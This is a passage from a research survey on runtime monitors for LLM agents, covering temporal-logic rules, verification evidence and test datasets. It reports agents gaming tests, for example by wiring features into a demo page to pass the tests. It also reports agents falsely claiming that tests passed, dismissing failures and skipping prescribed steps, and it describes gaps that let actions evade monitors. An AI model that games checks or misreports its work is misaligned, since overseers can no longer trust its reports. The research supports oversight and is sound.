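The rules fall into six layers with different weights. To see which layers' rules models break most often, the researchers gave seven models tasks built from twelve procedures, such as looping until a total reaches a target or treating odd and even numbers differently. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so a model can't guess the procedure from the names. Each task requires 2 to 50 tool calls. A program carries out the procedure correctly and derives the rules from the resulting trace. The table shows how often the models satisfied the rules in each layer, over 360 runs per model.

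| Layer | What the rules check | Weight | Lowest and highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | The agent took the prescribed branch and avoided the forbidden one | 2 | 65.2% and 100% |
| 2. Arguments from the prompt | Values given in the task reached the right tool | 1.5 | 74.1% and 100% |
| 3. Full sequence | All required calls occurred in the right overall order | 4 | 11.1% and 68.6% |
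| 4. Order of pairs | Individual pairs of calls were in the right order | 3 | 14.4% and 80.5% |
| 5. Number of calls | Each tool ran exactly as often as required | 3 | 86.4% and 98.3% |
| 6. Exact arguments | All arguments were right, including computed ones | 1 | 68.1% and 99.6% |

The models mostly called the right tools the right number of times, but in the wrong order. The full sequence was the weakest layer for all seven, partly because a single misplaced call among fifty fails the check. But the order of pairs, a more forgiving test, was the second-weakest layer for every model. The researchers think many of these violations are shortcuts, in which a model sends a batch of calls at once although the procedure requires it to wait for each result.

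A compliant run is not always successful. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of its runs but satisfied only 15% of the full-sequence rules. Qwen3-Next-80B had the highest full-sequence compliance, at 69%, but gave the right answer in only 43% of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still had an overall score of 0.735 because it satisfied most of the other rules, so an alarm based on a low score might miss the ordering problem. Fitness in conformance checking has the same weakness.

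In ordinary work, doing steps in the wrong order may be less of a problem than skipping them. *MANTRA* tested six models on procedures from company manuals and similar documents, and sorted 10,895 failed checks by cause. In 76% of them, the agent never made a call the check required, or never made it with the right arguments. This result plausibly differs from *AgentLTL*'s because an agent can rarely compute the answer to an arithmetic task without the prescribed calls, but it can often place an order without first checking the stock.

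### Did the answer come from the tools?

*AgentLTL* also has a rule for agents that answer from memory instead of looking. Let ent(a) be the file paths, identifiers and numbers in the final answer a, and out(τ) those that occurred in any tool result during the run τ. The answer is grounded if

∀e ∈ ent(a): e ∈ out(τ).

In the study, three models had to locate particular functions and classes in 16 public Python projects, using agents that could list directories and read files. Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly, and none of its answers were grounded. Gemma-4-31B answered 48.8% correctly, and none of those correct answers were grounded. A benchmark that grades only answers would have given full credit for every correct one.

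The models had probably seen the popular projects in training. Across all three models, the share of correct answers fell from 52% for popular projects to 24% for obscure ones, as we would expect if they were answering from memory. But the projects also differed in size and complexity, so popularity may not be the only cause.

An answer that names nothing passes automatically. When the researchers told the agents to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of grounded answers rose, but for the two larger models most of the increase came from refusals. The rule also doesn't check whether an answer is right, so an agent that reads two files and names the wrong one passes.

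It may also reject good answers. A language model that read the full traces judged 6.4% of the answers to be supported, while 20.9% passed the rule. The two agreed on 77.6% of the answers, but because both rejected most answers, they would agree about 75% of the time by chance. The figures imply that around six in ten of the answers the judge accepted failed the rule. A slight difference in how a path is written is enough to cause a failure, so the rule is better suited to selecting runs for review than to rejecting answers.

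### Solvers, contracts and combined monitors

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which expresses rules with five patterns: *Before*, *After*, *Seq* (one call and then another), *Forall* and *Exists*. The patterns can compare data between calls. For example, a rule can require that before a customer-service agent opens an order, it has looked up the customer, the lookup has succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer. A rule can also read a tool's current state through functions that the developer supplies.

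An *After* rule can require that a test be run after every edit, but not that it pass, because *After* rules cannot refer to the results of later calls. For the February rule, the developer would have to supply a function that reports whether the current version of the code has passed its tests.

Agent-C gives the proposed call, the run so far and all the rules to a solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of logical statements all true. Agent-C blocks the call if no continuation of the run can satisfy all the rules. Checking the rules together can catch conflicts that checking each one separately would miss. Suppose one rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, and another forbids it to close a certain file. Opening that file breaks neither rule yet, but the solver would find that the agent could no longer satisfy both.

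Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the policy in 7% of its retail runs and 30% of its airline runs without Agent-C, and in none with it. The absence of violations follows from the design, because a call that breaks a rule never runs, so it doesn't show that the rules capture the whole policy. A more informative result is that the share of retail tasks the agent completed while following the policy rose from 76.5% to 80.5%. The checks also added time, raising the average task with the open model Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds to 480.

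Xiao and colleagues write each rule as a contract with two parts. The assumption states what the agent's surroundings must provide, and the guarantee states what the agent must do. For instance, the assumption might be that the test tool returns a result, and the guarantee that the agent submits only after a pass. If the tool breaks down, the monitor reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. The monitor updates each contract separately and doesn't call a solver during the run, so the computation per step doesn't grow with the length of the trace. A separate analysis checks for conflicts between contracts before the run starts.

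In live tests on SOPBench, a collection of tasks with strict operating procedures, contracts raised the share of forbidden requests that the agent correctly declined from 32% to 98%. Success on permitted requests hardly changed, at 90% with contracts and 91% without them. Having a second language model judge every call instead was just as safe, but it blocked so much legitimate work that success fell to 24%.

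The contracts caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded unsafe SOPBench runs, and for 19 of 23 models they flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs. To check whether the misses came from misreading the traces, the team corrected the most influential fact in the rules, whether the agent's main action had succeeded, but recall rose only to 75.4%. The contracts missed most of the remaining runs because no rule covered what the agent had done wrong. The benchmark supplies its procedures in a structured form, so contracts written from an ordinary policy document might have larger gaps.

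Checking runs against the contracts also revealed skipped steps in runs that a benchmark had scored as successful. On phone-support tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful runs. Nearly all of Claude 3.7's successful runs also broke a rule, but usually a minor one against messaging the user and calling a tool in the same turn. A monitor with that rule would raise an alarm on almost every run, so the choice of which rules trigger alarms matters.

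Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, passes an agent's events to several monitors and combines their verdicts. It has no rule language of its own, and each monitor may use a different method. In a test with six unsafe and 28 safe requests, a temporal monitor checked for recent approvals and checkpoints, while an ordinary program checked where reports were being sent and whether they contained a secret key. Each monitor alone missed two unsafe requests, but together they blocked all six and none of the safe ones. Ferrando wrote the requests for the experiment, so the result shows that the monitors can work together, but not how often they would fail in practice.

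Ferrando also states exactly what a monitor must observe. If two runs look identical to the monitor but the rule holds in only one, no monitor with those observations can judge both correctly. Coding agents can easily create this situation, for example when a monitor recognises only edits made with the agent's editing tool. If the tests pass and the agent then changes the code with a shell command, the February state machine stays in "cleared" and accepts an untested change.

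| System | What its rules can express | How it reaches a verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentLTL* | Forward-looking operators, variables, counts, custom functions | Evaluates the formula on the trace | Compliance of 7 models on 12 procedures |
| Kamath and colleagues | Five patterns that compare data between calls; the tools' current state | A solver searches for a compliant continuation | 165 τ-bench tasks and 34 adversarial ones |
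| Xiao and colleagues | Forward-looking operators, counters, separate assumptions and guarantees | Updates each contract step by step | Live and recorded runs on four benchmarks |
| Ferrando | Whatever the connected monitors can express | Combines the monitors' verdicts | 34 constructed requests, plus smaller checks |

For a rule as simple as the one about untested edits, a small state machine is enough, and a solver adds overhead for little benefit. A solver becomes more useful when many rules interact, as in a long refund policy.

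### Where the rules come from

A monitor is only as good as its rules, which someone has to write. A few handwritten rules may be enough for a coding agent. The work grows when the rules come from a long policy, or when raw events have to be translated into facts such as "approved" or "contains a secret". In one of Ferrando's examples, that translation took 57 lines of code for six operations.

Language models can help write the rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn a written retail policy into Agent-C rules. Under these rules, Qwen3-8B completed 42.11% of the tasks and never broke the policy, the same results as with the handwritten rules. The generated rules contained some redundant checks, but these apparently did no harm. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one policy and one agent, and the two sets of rules could differ in ways these tasks didn't expose.

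Xiao and colleagues divide the translation into stages to make errors easier to spot. A language model first writes a formula with blanks, and an ordinary program fills them with conditions from a fixed list. The system then translates the finished formula back into plain English for a person to review. The team tested only rules that people had reviewed, so their results don't show how often the unreviewed translations were wrong.

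Language models may often get the meaning wrong when they translate a policy into temporal logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations on one benchmark had the right meaning. Those translations were into PDDL, a planning language, and each had to describe a whole situation and goal. A single temporal rule is usually much shorter, so the figure doesn't carry over directly, but the same kind of error is easy to make. If a policy says "submit only after the tests pass", a model might write a rule that accepts any earlier pass. The formula would be valid and look reasonable, but it would allow a run in which the agent edited the code after its only passing test.

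*MANTRA* uses a solver to look for such errors automatically. A language model (GPT-5.4) separately writes a set of checks and a model of the procedure from the same passage of a manual. The procedure model states what must be true before each action and what the action changes. The solver then looks for two kinds of disagreement. One is a run that passes the checks but takes an action whose conditions aren't met, which suggests that a check is missing. The other is a run that the procedure allows but a single check rejects, which suggests that this check is too strict. A language model proposes repairs, and the solver searches again.

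In one example, staff following a company's manual should take hardware from the warehouse if it is in stock and order it only if it is not. If none of the checks ruled out a purchase order for a monitor in stock, the solver could produce a run that includes such an order and still passes every check.

The researchers generated 703 test cases from six manuals. After up to five rounds of automatic repair, 297 passed validation, and people removed another 12, mostly for practical faults such as a check that required exact text. In total, 59% of the cases were discarded, which shows how often two readings of the same manual by the same language model still conflicted after repair. This figure isn't an error rate, because many of the discarded checks may have been correct and the model of the procedure wrong.

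Agreement doesn't guarantee that both readings are correct, since the language model could misread a passage the same way twice. The researchers inspected all the cases that passed and found no such error. The solver also compares only runs of up to 16 steps, because longer searches take much more time. That was enough for most of these tasks, but coding runs are often longer, and the solver would miss a disagreement that appears only in longer runs.

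A correctly translated rule can still be useless if the agent can satisfy it by doing nothing. For example, "every failed test is followed by a pass within twenty steps" holds in any run without tests. *MANTRA* therefore has two kinds of ordering check. "After" applies only if the call occurs, so an agent that never tests satisfies "any test must come after an edit". A monitor meant to detect skipped checks needs the second kind, "follows", which requires both calls to occur in the right order, so the same agent fails it.

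## If the agent ran a check, did it verify anything?

Any test satisfies a rule that only requires the agent to run one. Suppose the agent in the February example had finished by testing that the function returns a whole number. The test would pass, as it would have before the repair, and the monitor would accept the submission even if the function still returned 28 for every leap year.

A run can end without a verified result in five ways, and a plain event log shows only some of them.

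| Case | February example | Does an event log reveal it? | Extra field needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | The agent edits the function and submits | Yes | None, if the log labels tests correctly |
| Check before the last change | The test passes, then the agent edits the function again | Only if the log contains every edit | A hash of the code at each check and at submission |
| Check of the wrong thing | The test covers 2023, which is not a leap year | No | The result of the same check on the unfixed code |
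| Failed check ignored | The leap-year test fails, and the agent calls the failure unrelated | Only if the log stores results | Each test's name and result, now and on the starting code |
| Sound check, misreported result | The February test passes, and the agent reports that the whole test suite passed | No | Each claim in the final report, linked to the check behind it |

### What a log has to record

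*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts an action as verification if a candidate solution already exists and the agent actively obtains outside evidence about at least one requirement. Running a test, compiling the final program and deliberately inspecting an output file all count, but stating that the code looks correct does not. A narrow check counts only for the property it tests.

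Coding agents that have a test suite now rarely skip running it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps for which the log showed their tool calls. A monitor for skipped test runs would have flagged none of these steps. The study still confirmed 13 cases, across its four agents, in which the final message claimed more than the hidden tests supported.

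Rules about the order of events can miss an edit that the agent made with a shell command, so a hash of the code is a safer way to catch a check that came too early. *Loop Engineering* (2026) stores a record for every check,

e = ⟨claim, artifact, version, verifier, result, timestamp⟩,

and allows the agent to close a task G only if

∀q ∈ R ∃e: e.claim = q ∧ e.version = H(G) ∧ e.result = pass.

R is the set of claims that the task requires, and H(G) identifies the current version of the work. Every required claim needs a pass on that exact version. Any edit, whichever tool makes it, changes H(G), which cancels the earlier passes.

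*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found that six of the builders' final reports contradicted the records. In four of the six, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program worked on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

A check can test the wrong thing and still appear in the log as an ordinary pass. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examines five repair attempts in which the agent's script tested a stand-in for the real code. One script imported Django but supplied ready-made data, so the Django code that builds the query's ordering never ran. All five scripts also passed on the unfixed code.

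The log needs at least three possible results for each check: passed, failed and never ran. In one of Gao's cases, an agent's edit broke a Django function that the test program needed in order to start. Neither of the two requested test suites ran, but the agent claimed to have fixed the bug. Gao also shows that a helper script can print "all tests clean" when the program that should run the tests is missing.

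### When the report and the log disagree

Detecting misreporting requires comparing the agent's final message with the record of what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) annotated 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In one session, the agent filtered the output of a code checker called Biome down to little more than the number of files checked, then announced "All clean". A later check found a formatting error.

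Misreported test results are only a small part of the problem. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected. In 21 of these, the agent misstated the outcome of a check, in 12 it credited real work or results to the wrong version, and in 56 it treated an intermediate step as proof that the whole feature worked. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

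The team's detector, a prompted version of GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim in a report with the trajectory. On 2,356 claims, it had a precision of 91% and a recall of 87%. When the team simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it had a precision of 79% and a recall of 60%. Much of the benefit therefore came from specifying what to look for.

Models can also misread a result they have been given. Gao asked two models about 16 checks, with the records of the results either complete or missing. Of the 128 answers assigned, the models delivered 122, all with correct verdicts. But 16 of those answers misstated a fact about the check, and another 11 claimed more than the evidence allowed. A monitor that compared only the verdicts with the log would have accepted all 27.

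### What a passing test predicts

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how often agents submit faulty work after their own tests pass. The researchers built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each of ten coding agents worked through every chain. Each request started a new conversation, but the agent continued from the code that earlier requests left. After each submission, the researchers ran hidden tests without telling the agent the results.

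The agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. Overall, 8.6% of the submissions failed the hidden tests, and 59% of these failures followed a clean local test run. The published rates imply that about 61% of all submissions followed a clean run, so a clean run was almost as common before a failure as before a success. Submissions with a clean run failed 8.3% of the time, only slightly less than the overall rate.

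Checks miss failures partly because agents test what they have just written. In 38.5% of the cases where a chain first went wrong, the new feature passed all its hidden tests, and the agent had broken only something that worked before. Running the project's own test suite doesn't reliably prevent this. In a separate sample of 300 failures by five models, 184 followed a passing test run and a claim of success, and in half of those the passing run was the project's suite. In at least 43 of the 300, a test that later failed in the hidden grading had already appeared in the agent's own output, where its last mention still showed a failure.

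*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) found a similarly weak relationship between self-test and hidden-test results on larger tasks. Ten agents extended software features through 73 tasks, comprising 263 stages, in four programming languages. Each agent kept one conversation for the whole task and received no hidden-test results. Across the agents' runs, almost three quarters of the stages ended with a passing self-test, and 52.7% of these passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. Of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, 45.2% passed those hidden tests.

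Since some stages are easier than others, Wang and colleagues also compared agents on the same stage. In 161 stages, some agents finished with a passing self-test and others with a failing one. Averaged across those stages, the hidden-test pass rate was 52.9% after passing self-tests and 47.9% after failing ones, a gap of only five points. A passing self-test was even weaker evidence if the agent had already failed the previous stage. Of the 713 stages that followed a failure and ended with a passing self-test, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests.

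Agents usually keep working until their tests pass, so by the end they have fixed most of the faults those tests can detect. The remaining faults are mostly ones the tests can't detect. A passing final test is therefore weak grounds for silencing a monitor, even if earlier test runs helped the agent a great deal.

The scope of an agent's tests predicted the pass rate somewhat better than their results did. On stages where agents differed, the pass rate averaged 50.4% when the agent's tests covered every acceptance criterion and 38.5% when they covered only some. Agents that tested every criterion still left many faults, often because they had misread the specification and written tests based on the same misreading.

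A failing test is hard to interpret too. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present. It had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 cases. Some dismissals were probably right, since many of the stages passed the hidden tests. But the hidden tests covered only new behaviour, so the agent may still have caused some of the failures it dismissed. A monitor could settle many of these cases by running the failing test on the starting code.

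### Running the check on the unfixed code

A test that passes on the broken code can't show that the agent has repaired it. To measure this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt 110 repair tasks several times and saved the exact state of the files at every check. They then separated the agent's tests from its repair and reran each check on the original buggy code, the agent's version and the developers' fix.

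| Buggy code | Agent's version | Developers' fix | What the pass means | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Passes | Distinguishes the bug from a correct repair | 1,007 |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | Depends on details of the agent's own repair | 370 |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | Shows only that nothing it covers has broken | 1,141 |
| Passes | Passes | Fails | Misleading, because a correct repair would fail | 30 |

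Of the 2,548 comparable passes, 1,171 (46%) could not have revealed the bug. Of the ordinary runs, in which the agent got no feedback about the checks, 23.8% ended with a submission supported only by such passes. The true share of such passes in ordinary use may be higher than 46%, because in two thirds of the runs the researchers had prompted the agent to think about its evidence.

The quality of an agent's checks also helps predict whether its repair will succeed. A model that used only basic information about the tasks did hardly better than chance at predicting which repairs would succeed (AUROC 0.521). Adding the quality of the evidence from the agent's checks raised the AUROC to 0.694. But better evidence doesn't necessarily produce better repairs. When the researchers told the agent how its checks had performed on the buggy code, more runs ended with a check that could reveal the bug,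 but the success rate stayed at about 66%.

A live monitor can rerun checks on the buggy code, and each rerun took a median of 11 seconds. It can't use the developers' fix, which doesn't exist yet, so it can't recognise the 370 checks that depend on the agent's own version. New features are also hard to assess this way, because almost any test of a new function fails on the old code, where the function is missing. Xu and Wu set such import errors aside rather than count them as evidence.

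A monitor also shouldn't reject every check that passes both before and after a repair, because such a check can show that the repair hasn't damaged existing behaviour. That kind of damage was the most common first failure in BOBA chains. A sensible rule would require at least one test that failed before the repair and passes after it, plus a run of the existing tests.

Meeting the rule still doesn't prove that a repair is correct. Gao describes a Django bug in which calling *flush*, a command to send any waiting output immediately, had no effect. The project's test writes some text, calls *flush*, writes again and then asserts that a flush happened at some point. One agent made every write flush automatically and left *flush* itself broken. The test failed on the buggy code and passed on both the agent's version and the developers' fix, the best result in the table. When Gao cleared the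 record of flushes just before the explicit call to *flush*, the agent's version failed and the developers' fix passed.

### Removing the code under test

The check must also run the lines the agent changed. Coverage tools record which lines a test executes, and a test that never reaches the changed lines provides little evidence about them. But coverage is only a minimum. The Django test executed the line the agent had added, and a test can execute lines without examining their results.

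Deliberately breaking the code and seeing whether the test fails is more informative. Mutation testing does this systematically by making many small changes, such as turning "greater than" into "less than", and counting how many cause a test to fail. For the February function, a tester could restore the old value of 28. If the tests still pass, they don't detect the bug that was repaired.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) used a drastic version of this method. They asked two agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI with Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table from one web framework as a reusable library for another. They had 222 tests of the table's behaviour, which the agents could run in two of the three conditions. Each model did three runs per condition, for a total of 18. Because a library can't be tested on its own, the tests operated a small demonstration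 page that was supposed to use it.

Agents without access to the tests built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In 11 of the 12 runs with access, the agents used the tests and passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11 runs, at least one of four main features worked only because the agent had written it directly into the demonstration page, while the library's own version was unused or missing. One agent reported a finished implementation and "222 passed" when it had built no library.

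To confirm this, the study replaced parts of the library with code that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed. In a Claude run with the same total score, 12 of the 29 failed, as they should if the page used the library. The tests accurately measured how the page behaved, but the agent had been asked for a library. The study covered only one task and 18 runs, so it shows that this can happen but can't establish how often.

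### Independent checks

The simplest independent check is to have something other than the agent rerun its tests. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a system that does this on a trusted computer outside the agent's environment. The system issues a signed receipt tied to the exact code, and rejects the receipt if the code has changed or an hour has passed. This exposes outdated checks and false reports that tests passed. It doesn't expose tests that check the wrong thing, because they pass again when rerun.

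A check is stronger when someone else writes the tests. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tried this on three small web services. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times from a written specification and tested its own work. Then a second copy of the model, which could not see the builder's conversation or tests, wrote tests from the specification and added more after reading the code. Sion and April ran both sets of tests on versions of the services that each contained one of 46 planted faults.

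The builder's tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average, and the verifier's tests 95.4%. The verifier did better on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one, and the same on the rest. The builder tended to leave out tests for interactions that it had programmed correctly. For example, its tests never detected the fault that made a safeguard against duplicate payments work per login session instead of per user. The builder's own services passed every hidden test, so the study shows how well the tests would catch a later mistake, not whether they catch the builder's actual mistakes.

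GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, detected 85.1%, the same as the builder's own tests. In this study, the fresh start helped but changing the provider did not. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may be worse at the task.

After the runs, Sion and April discovered a defect in their own test software. It called every test function without arguments, but many of the verifiers' tests used a standard pytest feature to supply them. Those tests crashed on every program, including the correct reference version, and made up 282 of the 323 verifier tests the researchers had counted as invalid. A builder had noticed the problem during the experiment. It replied that the reported faults came from how the tests were called, and left its code unchanged.

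The conclusion about planted faults still held, because the researchers had excluded invalid tests from that comparison. The effect on release decisions was much larger. A gate that required every test to pass would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. It would still have blocked eight with the defect corrected, because one wrong test is enough to block a program. If 0.7% of tests are wrong, about the rate for this verifier, a suite of 100 has an even chance of including at least one wrong test. A gate therefore needs a process for disputing individual tests, and it should report a test that can't run as unusable rather than failed.

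A verifier can also repeat the agent's mistakes. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) therefore has the verifier work out the expected answer from the specification, without following the agent's method. Before approving, the verifier must also assess whether a wrong answer could have passed the same check.

Separately written tests have missed many faults in real projects. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) tested older models' repairs with tests generated by a dedicated tool. Of the initial repairs that passed these tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o failed the withheld evaluation. Current models are also poor at reviewing finished work. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge pairs of correct and incorrect implementations from their chains, and 53% of the verdicts were right. Seven models accepted at least 77% of the incorrect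 implementations, while the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Sion and April's verifier worked with small services, precise specifications and planted faults, so its advantage may be considerably smaller on the mistakes that agents make in large projects.

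## Which recorded trajectories can a monitor be tested on?

To measure a monitor's recall and false-alarm rate, researchers need recorded runs for which they already know whether and where the agent went wrong. Tens of thousands of runs are public, but most collections lack something needed to test a loop or skipped-check monitor fairly.

### What a test set needs

A test set needs healthy runs as well as failures, and a handful of healthy runs isn't enough. A monitor that wrongly flags 11% of healthy runs still has about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 25.

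A run can succeed despite containing errors. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) searched 1,828 runs of multi-agent systems for "implicit failures", local errors that did not decide the outcome on their own. They found implicit failures in 54.3% of the 258 successful runs, leaving 118 without any, and found none in a quarter of the failed runs. About one implicit failure in six was an unnecessary or repetitive action, which a loop monitor might rightly flag.

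The labels should also give the step at which the failure begins. If a run has only one label, an alarm at step 3 counts as correct even if the agent worked well until step 20. Planting failures provides exact starting steps but can make those steps predictable. TrajAD favoured the middle of a run when planting errors. In early tests, models scored around 71.5% on locating the error, often by guessing the right step without recognising what was wrong with it. TrajAD therefore also required models to give a description of the error that resembled the true one.

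Planted failures may also differ in kind from spontaneous ones. Dubey ran agents 30 times without planting any failures, at a high temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. Eleven runs failed. In seven the agent stopped without an answer, and in three it made up a count. The monitors that had worked on planted failures ranked these runs no better than chance, while a five-line check for an empty or unfinished last step found all seven silent stops. Some kinds of spontaneous failure can also be too rare to study. Dubey planned to test the detection of made-up figures on at least 10 cases, but 55 new runs produced only two.

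### The available collections

Most of the collections in the table below come from work on failure detection. TRAIL consists of 148 long traces with human annotations. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a set of failed multi-agent runs in which three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step.

Three others come from security research. AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. STAC contains attacks that combine harmless-looking tool calls into a harmful sequence, and R-Judge contains records of safe and unsafe agent behaviour. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed all three through a temporal-logic monitor. The figures for them come from that study.

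| Collection | Runs | Agents and models | Labels | Healthy runs | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | 1,642 | Seven multi-agent systems; mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14 failure modes per run, mostly from a language model | 17% successes in a subset of 1,048 | Yes |
| TRAIL | 148 | Agents on GAIA and SWE-bench Lite | Errors, from human annotators | Unclear | Yes |
| Who&When | Logs from various systems | Multi-agent systems | Responsible agent and decisive step, from experts | None | Yes |
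| AFTraj-2K | About 2,300 | Various agents and frameworks | Decisive step in failed runs | 59% of runs with at least four steps | Yes |
| ATBench | 1,000 | Tool-using agents | Safe or unsafe, per run | Some; share unclear | Yes |
| TrajAD's dataset | 63,484 | Expert runs, half of them altered by a language model | Planted error and its first step | 50% | No link in the paper |
| Graphectory | 4,000 | SWE-agent and OpenHands; DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Devstral-Small, Claude Sonnet 4 | Benchmark result; wasteful patterns found by rule | No label for healthy runs | Yes |
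| Dubey | 2,823 | Three agent frameworks; Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Planted failure and its first step | About 65% | Yes |
| IBM's cycle data | 1,575 | One stock-market assistant | Bad cycle or not, per run | 96% | Unconfirmed |
| AgentDojo | About 36,700 | GPT-4o and others on banking, Slack, travel and office tasks | Whether the attack and the task succeeded | 2% of GPT-4o runs had no attack | Yes |
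| STAC | 483 | Attack chains derived from two other benchmarks | Harmful final step | None | Yes |
| R-Judge | 571 | Agents in several domains, including smart homes | Safe or unsafe, per run | 47% | Yes |

The IBM data would be the most realistic choice for testing loop detection, since its loops arose spontaneously in a small share of runs. But it has only 57 positive cases, all from one application, and it is unclear whether George and colleagues have released it. Dubey's runs are public, and every planted loop has a verified starting step, though most of the runs come from small models.

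Monitors for skipped checks are harder to test. MAST labels whole runs for missing or incomplete verification but doesn't mark the step that should have contained the check. The Graphectory runs include many spontaneous omissions by coding agents, but the only labels for these omissions come from the same phase rules that a monitor would use.

The number of runs in a dataset can overstate its value for testing a monitor. AgentDojo's GPT-4o runs include 6,680 with an attack, but these are combinations of a much smaller number of tasks, injected instructions and attack methods. Only 123 usable runs had no attack. In MAST, Huang and colleagues could verify the outcomes of 1,048 runs. Of these, 223 came from a system called HyperAgent and all failed, so a monitor trained on these outcomes could score well by learning to recognise HyperAgent's log format. Copies of MAST also differ in size, and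 the version that Stanford AIMS Lab lists has 1,242 runs.

Most of these agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025. Even *MASIF*, which appeared in October 2026, mainly contains runs by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Strong recent models seem to fail more often through poor verification than through loops, so a monitor's results on these collections may be a poor guide to how useful it would be today. Rerunning the old tasks with a newer model isn't enough, because each label describes a single run and the new runs would need their own. When Liu, Chen and colleagues reran an unchanged agent three times on each of 153 tasks where it had looped or broken its plan, the problem recurred in at least two of the three runs on only 86 tasks.

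*Repair or Resample?* (2026) includes the annotators' initial labels and reasons as well as the final verdicts, so anyone who tests a monitor on it can separate the clear cases from those on which the annotators disagreed.

### What the security logs leave out

Kekatos and colleagues wanted to test rules about history, such as "an irreversible action requires an earlier approval". If P means "at some earlier step", the rule is

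∀a G(destructive(a) → P approved(a)).

If a log never records approvals, P approved(a) is always false, and the rule shrinks to

∀a G ¬destructive(a),

or "never do anything destructive". A list of forbidden words would reach the same verdicts, so the test says nothing about the value of temporal logic.

The team found explicit approvals in none of AgentDojo's 6,899 GPT-4o runs, 6 of STAC's 483 and 2 of R-Judge's 571. None of the three collections had real timestamps, a structured record of how an action changed the environment, or any indication of whether the action was reversible. The object of an action was recoverable in 34% to 47% of runs.

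Better log processing would not have helped much. An AgentDojo run has only one user message, which states the task, so the user never gets a chance to approve an action. Users do reply in STAC, and a search of their messages found permission in 39 runs, but it came before the harmful step in only three. As a control, the team examined 1,980 customer-service runs from τ-bench, whose policies require the agent to ask before it changes a booking or an order. In 52.5% of these runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change. Agent logs can therefore contain approvals, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks for testing a security monitor.

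Similarly, a test set for skipped checks needs trajectories in which the agent was able to run tests. Logs from an agent that couldn't run them can't be used to tell whether a monitor would notice a missing test.

Kekatos and colleagues propose logging twelve fields for every event. Their schema is meant for security rules, but the table shows how the same fields would help detect loops and skipped checks.

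| Fields | Use in loop rules | Use in skipped-check rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, action, object | Recognise that two calls are the same | Tell an edit from a test, and see what the test covered |
| State before, state after | See whether anything changed between identical calls | Confirm that the agent tested the version it submitted |
| Timestamp | Separate regular waiting from rapid repetition | Enforce time limits, such as a check within the last hour |
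| Actor, session ID | Keep different agents' calls apart | See who ran the check, and in which run |
| Approval ID | Little use | Find a missing human approval |
| Recipient | Tell apart messages to different people | Check that an approval covers this recipient |
| Source, trust domain | Little use | Confirm that evidence came from a trusted tool |

The state fields matter most for coding agents, where they would serve the same purpose as a hash of the files. The trust domain matters when someone may tamper with the evidence. In a test on banking runs, one planted line that looked like an account record made a simple monitor accept the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the cases it had previously flagged.

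The schema is still incomplete for detecting loops and skipped checks, because it has no field for a call's full arguments or for the observation it returned. A log with only these twelve fields could show that an agent called the same test five times, but not whether the test ran or whether it failed in the same way each time.

Processing a log can also introduce errors. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by keywords, and the keyword "ack", meant to identify approvals, also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. They corrected this, but their final rules still classified only 47 of 54 tool names exactly as a person had.

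### Adding labels to old runs

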